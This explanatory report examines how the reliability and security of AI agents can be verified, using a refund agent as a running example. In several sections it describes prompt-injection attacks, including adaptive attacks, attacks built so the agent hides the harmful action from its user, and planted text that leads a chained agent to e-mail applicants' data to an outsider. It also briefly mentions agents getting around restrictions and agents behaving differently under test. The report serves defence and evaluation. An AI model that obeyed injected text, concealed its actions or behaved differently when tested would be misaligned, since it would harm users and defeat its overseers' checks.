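*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports such results more practically, by sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The refund shop could automate the kinds of request in the "always" group, keep employees on the "never" group, and focus its testing on the rest.

### How errors build up over many steps

An agent must be far more accurate on each step to complete long tasks reliably than to complete short ones. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the agent will get 100 steps in a row right 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right.

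The kettle refund takes four tool calls, so an agent that gets each call right 99% of the time gets the whole job right 96% of the time. At 1,000 such requests a day, about 39 would contain at least one wrong step.

This calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes go uncorrected. If the agent or its harness catches nine errors in ten before they do damage, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. A coding agent can often detect a mistake because the program crashes, but a refund agent that misreads a purchase date gets no such signal.

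Steps and runs also aren't fully independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that if runs were independent, pass^k would equal the single-run success rate raised to the power k, but real agents often deviate from this. An early misreading can spoil every later step, which concentrates errors in fewer tasks than the formula predicts. The 37% is therefore more useful as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast for any particular agent.

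### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the shop wants to know how often the agent pays without the identity check, and runs n independent cases without seeing it happen once. The true rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails at rate p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%.

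| What the shop wants to show | Clean cases needed | Days of requests | Cost at $6 per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 6 in 1,000 | 500 | Half a day | $3,000 |
| At most 6 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | $30,000 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 | $180,000 |
| At most 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,000 | $18 million |

The top row is the error rate below which checking every refund cost more than it saved in the earlier example. A shop can establish in an afternoon that its agent's error rate is below that level, but it would need more than eight years to rule out a failure that happens once in a million cases.

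An agent that only just meets the target will nearly always fail the test. If it errs on average once in 10,000 cases, it has a 5% chance of handling 30,000 without an error. Even an agent with a tenth of that error rate has only a 74% chance of passing. The shop could allow one error, but it would then need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

Calling a run clean also requires checking it for errors. If the shop's check detects only 60% of errors, the shop needs 50,000 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000. This makes conduct checks attractive where a program can do them. A program can compare the time stamps of payments with those of identity checks at almost no cost per case, but a person has to decide whether the kettle was really broken.

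By this standard, benchmarks are very small. An agent that completed 26 airline tasks five times each without breaking a rule would have 130 clean runs, which puts an upper bound of about 2% on its violation rate. Runs of the same task resemble each other, so a cautious reader might count only the 26 tasks, which raises the bound to about 11%. The Vietnamese bank's sanctions trial was of similar size. Even if it had consisted only of its 27 correct cases, with no missed matches, the true miss rate could still have been as high as about 11%.

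### Why the evidence wears out

The bound applies only to the system that the shop tested, and suppliers change their systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author once headed the US regulator of national banks, proposes that every claim about an agent's reliability carry an expiry date and a list of changes that void it. A new model version, an extra tool, wider credentials or a weakened control can each void a claim. Tuan and Sanyal likewise tie their proposed certificate to one version of an agent.

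If the refund agent's supplier updates the model every month, the shop finishes its 30,000 cases just as the next version arrives. Some of the evidence from the old version may still apply. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that require a full retest from those that require a partial one or none, but it is hard to judge which kind a new model is. Programmers who change one function in ordinary software can often trace what depends on it, while retraining a model can alter its behaviour anywhere.

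The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If one customer in a thousand writes in a language that the agent handles badly, 30,000 cases include about 30 such customers. Thirty results without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 10% for that group, so the shop has to test rare groups separately if it cares about them. More runs also won't help if the agent behaves differently when a case looks like a test.

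Correlated failures are the least visible of these problems. Imagine that the service that sends identity codes breaks down for one day in every 300, and that the agent treats the lack of a reply as confirmation. On that day it pays 1,000 customers without verifying their identity. Its long-run failure rate is one in 300, yet a 30-day trial has a 90% chance of missing the bad day. The shop would then conclude from 30,000 clean cases that the rate was at most one in 10,000, when it was about 33 times that. Because these failures come a whole day at a time, 30 clean days rule out only a rate of more than about one bad day in ten.

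The fault tests in the Princeton study address this sort of problem by causing the breakdown deliberately, but they cover only breakdowns that somebody thought of. Breakdowns can also be correlated beyond one shop. Hsu and colleagues point out that when a company builds many agents on one platform, a compromised tool or an overly broad set of permissions turns up in all of them at once, and testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal this.

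### The targets in aviation and industry

Other industries set much stricter targets. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and SIL 4, the top level in an industrial standard for safety systems, requires a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the aviation target is a rate per hour, while the industrial one appears to be a probability for each time the system has to act.

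By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the industrial figure would take 300,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days of refunds. The aviation target would take three billion flight hours, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously, so nobody certifies aircraft by testing alone. Aviation standards also require software that behaves identically each time, a structured development process and an analysis of how each part might fail. Engineers can then argue from the design that a failure is improbable and use tests to confirm the argument.

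No comparable design argument exists for a language model. Rabanser and colleagues add that classical reliability engineering needs three things that agents in general lack: a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of the demands on the system, and fixed operating conditions. A general assistant that browses the web has none of them. The refund agent comes closer to having all three, because its rules define most failures, the shop's past requests show what customers ask for, and a contract could stop the supplier from changing the model without notice.

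The refund agent also doesn't need to meet aviation's reliability target. At one harmful error in 10,000 cases and $1,000 of damage per error, the shop and the outsiders together lose about $100 a day. That may be acceptable for refunds, but the same error rate would be intolerable for an agent that controls a chemical plant.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

When an event is rare, ordinary sampling produces very few runs in which it occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this approach as computationally infeasible for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Several recent papers present methods intended to estimate such probabilities with less computing.

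One approach, importance sampling, tests an altered version of the model that fails much more often. Each failure is then weighted by the probability that the original model would have produced that output, divided by the probability that the altered one would. Say the altered agent skips the identity check in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those 100 runs. The estimated failure rate for the original is then 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Finding 100 such failures by testing the original model would take about 10 million runs.

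*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the weakness of this method is that the altered model may miss some of the ways the original fails. For example, the original refund agent might skip the check when a customer pleads urgency or when a log loads slowly. If the altered agent almost never skips it because of a slow log, most estimates will leave out that risk, and the occasional run that includes it will carry so much weight that the estimate becomes useless.

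In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of the altered one. They start many outputs, stop at intervals, and shift their computing budget towards the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. They weight the outputs to correct for this uneven sampling. They report more efficient and more dependable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

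A related technique splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, with one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passing it. An evaluator can estimate a one-in-ten probability with a few hundred runs. *Estimating Rare Events* also proposes a way to score such estimates against known answers, since underestimates hide real dangers and overestimates waste auditors' time.

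None of this yet gives the shop a failure rate for its agent. *Iterative Unalignment* estimates how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, but the shop's agent talks with thousands of different customers, who each reply to what it writes. The evaluator must also specify the failure in advance. The methods need access to the model that an AI developer's customers seldom have. Importance sampling uses the model's output probabilities, and Liu and colleagues use its internal activity. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence because the ordinary interfaces to models such as GPT-4 and Claude provide neither.

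### How much of the barrier is technical

For severe harms, the barrier to verification is technical. Even with ideal contracts and incentives, nobody could yet show that a general-purpose agent fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, or even once in a million tasks. No design argument supports such a claim, testing can't establish rates that low, and the methods for estimating rare failures don't yet cover complete agents working among people. No known training method makes agents fully consistent or able to predict reliably when they will err.

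For moderate harms, most of what is missing is institutional. Suppliers can already run each test case several times, report results by type of case, simulate broken tools and repeat the tests after an update. Yet most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, and Hsu and colleagues find no published standard in finance for specifying an agent's permitted actions in a form that others can test. Developers could also use the methods for rare failures on their own models, or let outsiders do so.

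Shops could also pool their evidence. A thousand shops with 1,000 requests a day each would produce three million cases in three days, enough in principle to test for a failure that occurs once in a million. The institutional problems are that the shops would have to use the same configuration, agree on what counts as a failure and share their records. They would also have to check every case. A program could use the logs to check that no payment came before the identity check, but having people check whether each customer's claim was true would still cost $18 million.

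## Manipulated inputs and enforceable limits on what an agent may do

A long run of tests without a failure is evidence about future cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones. Thieves look for cases where the agent fails, and once they find a message that works, they can send it again. Tests using messages from thirty thousand honest customers may not include anything like it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

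A language model receives everything as one stream of text. For the refund agent, this stream contains the shop's policy, the customer's message and the order record, and the model has to infer which parts to obey. Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. The payment service reads whatever arrives in the "amount" field as a number, so nobody can use that field to give it a new command. Prompt injection works because a language model has no equivalent of that field.

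Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text that a tool returns, and some companies add filters that screen incoming text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such defences generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

The refund agent is hard to protect because it can't ignore every request in the text it reads. The shop wants it to act on "my kettle arrived broken, please refund me" but disregard anything a customer has no right to demand, and both can arrive in one message. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user's instruction named no action and left the agent to do whatever the text called for. "Deal with today's messages" is an instruction of this kind.

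### Why known attacks set no upper limit

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to each defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that make the trusted instructions more prominent, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. The researchers gave their attackers large amounts of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computation that took.

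Ma and colleagues used a weaker attacker, which makes few attempts and learns only whether each one succeeded. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker succeeded 28% of the time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final reply, so that the user would not notice. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

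Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 600 attempts. But real attempts aren't independent, and no attempt succeeded in the other 24 scenarios. Participants also had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

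Newer models do better on this test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the competition as now recurring, with American and British government institutes as partners. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

That last figure comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, who argue that the problem remains unsolved. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker plants text to make an agent do something unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a health reading while booking a tutor. Sixteen AI agents, all running on Gemini 4 Argon, then searched for wording that worked and shared notes as they went, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

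| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all 320 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

When an older model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, 100 clean results suggest a failure rate of at most 3%. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts. The rule assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones, so the 3% limit does not apply to a stronger attacker.

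Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that Google normally runs outside the model, so customers should see lower rates. They also chose mostly harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse. This makes the test more relevant to the refund agent, because a $50 refund also looks harmless. In a smaller test with the commercial protections on, another version of their attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

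*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering older and newer models, reports that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. This figure isn't comparable with the others because some studies count attempts while others count scenarios or runs, and their attackers differ in skill. None of the studies gives the rate a shop should expect, which depends on who attacks it and how persistently.

### Rules outside the model

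The shop can limit what the agent does, regardless of what the model has read, by using a permission layer. This is a program between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each requested action by fixed rules. It doesn't have to detect an attack, and it works the same way whether a bad request comes from an attacker's text or from the agent's own mistake, a distinction that matters in US guidance on incidents.

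Ma and colleagues found some support for this approach. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's privileges by rule, also held against an adaptive attacker.

For the refund agent, the layer could allow a refund only if all of these conditions hold:

- the code service has recorded a correct answer from the customer's phone in the last 15 minutes;
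- the item arrived in the last 30 days;
- this refund plus any earlier ones on the order come to no more than the customer paid;
- the money goes back to the original means of payment;
- the amount is at most $200, unless an employee has approved it;
- this refund plus everything already paid today comes to no more than $60,000.

The layer takes each fact from the system that holds it. The agent's report that it has confirmed the customer's identity has no effect unless the code service has a matching record.

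| What goes wrong | Does the layer stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent pays before the identity check | Yes |
| The agent refunds $150 for a $50 kettle | Yes |
| The agent refunds the same kettle twice | Yes |
| The agent sends the money to a thief's card | Yes |
| A customer claims that a working kettle is broken | No |
| The agent turns away an honest customer | No |
| The agent quotes a rule that doesn't exist | No |

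The refund for the working kettle is permitted but undeserved. It meets every condition, and the layer can't refuse it because no system records whether the kettle boils water. But the layer greatly reduces what an attacker can gain. Even someone who can make the agent agree to anything gets back only what they paid for a recent order, so at most they get a free kettle. A group of such people could still use up the daily cap and leave honest customers waiting.

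The shop can restrict what the agent sees in the same way. If the order system shows the agent only the orders of the customer whose identity the code service has confirmed, the agent never sees anyone else's address and can't disclose it.

### What a proof can cover

A permission layer is simple enough for formal verification. For the daily cap of $60,000, let T be the total paid so far today, starting at zero. The layer pays a refund r only if T + r is at most $60,000, and then adds r to T. So if T is within the cap before a request, it is still within the cap afterwards, whether the layer pays or refuses. By induction, no sequence of requests can exceed the cap. Testing could not establish this, because testers cannot think of and try every possible sequence.

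The proof holds only under its assumptions, one of which is that the layer handles requests one at a time. Suppose T is $59,850 when two refunds of $150 arrive together. If the layer checks both before updating the total, each appears to bring it to exactly $60,000, and the shop pays $60,150. A proof that allowed for simultaneous requests would expose this error.

Another assumption is that every payment passes through the layer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got around their restrictions through a service they were allowed to use, so the shop also has to check for other routes to its money.

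The layer must also refuse whenever it can't get an answer, for example when the code service breaks down. The drawback is that honest customers then have to wait. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the software vendor Permit.io, discusses this choice and reports that the US National Security Agency warns against checking permissions only once, when an agent starts up.

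No comparable proof covers the model's judgement. Proving that the agent pays only deserving customers would require a mathematical definition of "deserving" and a way to show that the model applies it correctly to every possible message, and nobody has either.

### Separating instructions from data

Other designs change how the agent handles text. CaMeL, introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. A planning model receives only trusted instructions and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before each tool call.

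In the refund agent, the planning model would receive the shop's policy but not the customer's message. Its program would get the order number and the reason for the return from the quarantined model, send the code, look up the order, and pay if the conditions held. Text hidden in a message could make the quarantined model return a false reason, but it couldn't make the agent e-mail a customer list to a stranger, because the program has no step for doing so.

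Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which planned branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. A customer who lies about the kettle therefore still gets the money, as with the permission layer.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first two agents safely handled text planted in the applicant database as data, but the second included it in its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the text as an instruction, and the agent e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any system in which agents call other agents lacks control-flow integrity if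 even one tool returns untrusted text.

Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they built, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The benchmark extends AgentDojo, whose attacks are fixed, so the design itself is stronger evidence about new attacks than these percentages are.

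Separation can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because the planning model has to choose the steps before anything has read the message. If a customer reports a broken kettle, a wrong address and a lost gift card in one message, the plan may lack a necessary step. If this happened in 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests, employees would have to handle those 100 requests. Even if each took no longer than a check that costs $6, this would cost $600 a day.

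Researchers disagree about how large the loss is. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Ma and colleagues conclude that most defences either sacrifice considerable usefulness or are insecure.

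*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces a further weakness in CaMeL's guarantee to the programming language. The planning model writes in a restricted form of Python, and some of Python's features make a program hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will flow.

### Whose authority the agent uses

A permission layer can apply the right rules only if it can identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. Many companies let agents log in with an employee's account. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and if it issues a refund, the records show that the employee issued it.

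NIST set out an alternative in ten design tenets, which Booth and three co-authors published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their main demands:

- each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it;
- its access is minimal, temporary and revocable;
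- people step in when the stakes rise;
- what the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try;
- its actions go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter.

The shop could issue the refund agent a digital pass for each case. The pass would state that this agent, acting for the service desk, may refund up to $50 on one order in the next ten minutes, so someone who stole the pass could do little with it.

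Such a pass also helps against the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. A customer has no right to read a stranger's order, but an agent with access to every order could read it for them. According to Biometric Update, NIST's remedy combines four ideas from the tenets. In the shop, delegation means that the agent's request carries the customer's identity, and least privilege means that the pass gives access only to that customer's orders. Policy separation means that the rule is in the order system rather than in the model's instructions, and deterministic decisions mean that the order system always answers the same request in the same way.

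NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains one difficulty, which is that the least access an agent needs is hard to define when its behaviour changes as it gathers information. The refund agent mostly avoids this problem because it has five tools and a short policy. It is harder to avoid for a general office assistant, because nobody knows in advance which files it will need.

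Work on telling a person from that person's agent is also still at an early stage, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on an earlier NIST post. A shop whose customers send their own agents to ask for refunds would face this problem immediately.

### Tamper-evident records and attestation

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the shop should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider.

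The log shows that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, but not that they were accurate or that none are missing. The code service and the payment service, rather than the agent, should therefore write the entries.

Hardware attestation provides evidence of which software is running. A chip computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the result with a key that the program can't access. The shop compares this hash with that of the version it tested and approved. If the two match, the shop can tell that the same version is now handling its refunds.

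*Technology Innovation Institute* (Aaraj, 2026), a Fortune commentary by the head of that institute, argues that attestation, protected records and strong identity together can prove that an approved agent used only authorised data and tools and followed the required policies. Aaraj specialises in this technology and so has an interest in its adoption, but the claim is plausible for policies that a program can check. Such proof doesn't show that the agent's decision was correct. If a customer persuaded the approved agent to wrongly refund a working kettle, the attestation would still be valid and the log intact.

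### Which obstacles are technical

Prompt injection is a technical barrier that better contracts would not remove. No known training method makes a model reliably separate instructions from data, and tests can't rule out attacks that a more skilled attacker would find. Defining the minimum access a general-purpose agent needs is also partly a technical problem.

The main obstacle to enforceable limits on the refund agent is institutional. Programmers have written rules like its six conditions for decades, and the shop already has the records needed to apply them, but often no one insists that the work be done. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's observation that early deployments are "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security", with results that include shared credentials and overly broad access.

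Attestation faces both kinds of obstacle. The hardware exists, but if the agent's model runs in a supplier's data centre, the shop depends on the supplier for the signed hash. Aaraj also calls for open standards so that no single cloud provider or model developer decides what counts as proof.

Even with all of this in place, the shop would have to examine a sample of the claims to find out how many of the permitted refunds were deserved.

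## Checking by people and by other AI systems

If an employee costs the shop $24 an hour, the $6 check takes 15 minutes. One person can check 32 requests in an eight-hour day, so checking all 1,000 requests a day would take about 31 people. An employee could probably have granted the refund in the same 15 minutes, so the agent would save the shop little.

Sampling takes much less work, because the number of cases the shop has to sample hardly depends on how many the agent handles. The 500 clean cases that put the error rate below 0.6% are enough whether the shop receives 1,000 requests a day or a million. But a sample doesn't stop any particular bad refund. A person, a program or another AI system has to check each case to do that.

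### Approving, reviewing and interrupting

An employee who approves each step can stop a harmful action before it happens. But the refund agent makes about four tool calls per request, so 1,000 requests a day produce about 4,000 prompts. Each prompt also shows one action without its context, so an employee who sees only "refund $50" can't tell that the agent refunded the same kettle an hour ago.

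An employee who reviews the finished case can see the whole run, but by then the agent has already sent the money and the e-mail. Someone who reviews only the outcome would also miss a skipped identity check.

An employee who stands ready to interrupt the agent spends no time on routine cases but has to notice a problem while it is happening, and a refund takes seconds. Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The button helps only if somebody is watching, understands what the agent is doing, and presses it before the agent pays.

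### How closely people look

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Planting an error is a better test of whether people check carefully. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which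 now replaces most of these permission requests by default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. An engineer about to change a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline, and Anthropic was studying a feature it wanted to promote. Still, a result this low makes it hard to rely on routine approval as a safeguard.

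Users seem to look harder at larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those users probably changed their minds about what they wanted, but the contrast with smaller decisions suggests that an organisation gets more useful reviews by asking its reviewers fewer, larger questions.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about its current state. The operator is therefore least prepared at the rare moments when they have to step in.

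They describe several ways in which this could happen with agents, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Effect | Evidence from people overseeing agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval fatigue: people stop reading what they approve | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Repeated alerts in clinical software |
| Automation bias: people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong | Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code that passes its tests is correct | Experiments with decision aids |
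| Lost awareness: people who watch instead of working lose track | Developers report feeling distant from the code they must review | Research on automation since the 1990s, including drone control |
| Lost skill: people forget how to do the task, or never learn it | None that the paper cites | Doctors who used AI during colonoscopies |

Some direct evidence therefore suggests that approval fatigue occurs within a single session. The long-term loss of skill is a plausible inference from other kinds of work, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which would be surprising if they had stopped paying attention.

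Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' approval. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make mistakes even harder for the next user to spot. This is a hypothesis, and the paper does not measure the whole loop.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it happens. It adds that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why checking an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

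Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that users rarely study explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can anchor the user's judgement. A third group expects better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that developers who train agents on human approval need people who examine the agents' work before approving it.

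The paper proposes many remedies. An employee could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly handle cases without AI. The company could avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from a quick approval. It could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports insert images of prohibited items into baggage scans.

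The refund shop doesn't yet know what share of false claims its employee catches, but it could estimate this by planting some. If it mixed 50 into a month of reviews and the employee caught 30, the catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is the rate at which the $6 check only just paid for itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cautions that planted errors can overstate how many real ones a reviewer would catch.

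Most of these remedies make review better but slower. Breaks, rotation and recording a decision first all reduce how many cases one person can check. A shop that adopted all the remedies might need 40 checkers instead of 31. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them think harder.

### Code review under a doubled load

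Software companies already have to decide what to do when agents produce more than people can review. Programmers submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company. The company's chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI.

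| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because it also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Combining the shares with the volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The agents' output grew much faster than human review did.

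Yet the share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out slower damage.

One explanation is that the remaining checks were good enough. Another is that human review hadn't been catching many serious defects, so the company lost little by skipping it. A third is that the defects exist but nobody has found them. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A dormant security hole doesn't cause a revert, and neither does working code that no employee understands.

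Other data from the company are inconclusive. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The company could learn more by having experts examine a random sample of year-old changes that no person reviewed.

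Review isn't getting much quicker either. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes at their company took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging. They found no difference in the number of review rounds, so overloaded reviewers may have caused the delay. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

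This was one company with a public target and no limit on its AI spending, and other projects have kept more of their code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical public project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that do skip review seem to choose by risk, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without it but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Merging tests without review is riskier than it looks, because developers rely on them to catch errors in later changes.

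In many projects, another AI system now reviews the code an agent writes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that, among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, AI systems alone reviewed 58% and people alone reviewed 8%. People may also have inspected some of the pull requests without leaving a comment.

### More code, few more releases

If a company requires people to check the extra work, that work can pile up waiting for review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

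Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights, a single stage of such a model looks like this:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the stage's output, A is the amount of code that reaches the stage, and H is human effort. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling A while H stays fixed raises Y by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

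The data fit this explanation but don't show that review is the bottleneck. People also decide what to build, test it and choose when to publish it. Developers may also put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage, so the missing releases may not have been very valuable.

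### When tests and AI systems do the checking

Software doesn't get tired, but it needs a precise requirement to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks formal proof as the best evidence, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical measurements, with a model's opinion near the bottom. For the refund agent, a ledger entry showing $50 going back to the right card is strong evidence, while another model's view that the kettle was probably broken is weak.

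Tests can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems with automatic tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share is high partly because OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious, and the flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. Tests that accept bad solutions are harder to find because developers have little reason to investigate a pass.

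A second AI system can judge things that no simple test covers, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the refund agent makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewing model catches 90% of them, so three get through. Adding a second reviewer that independently catches 90% of errors would leave 0.3 on average, but one that misses the same errors as the first reviewer would leave all three.

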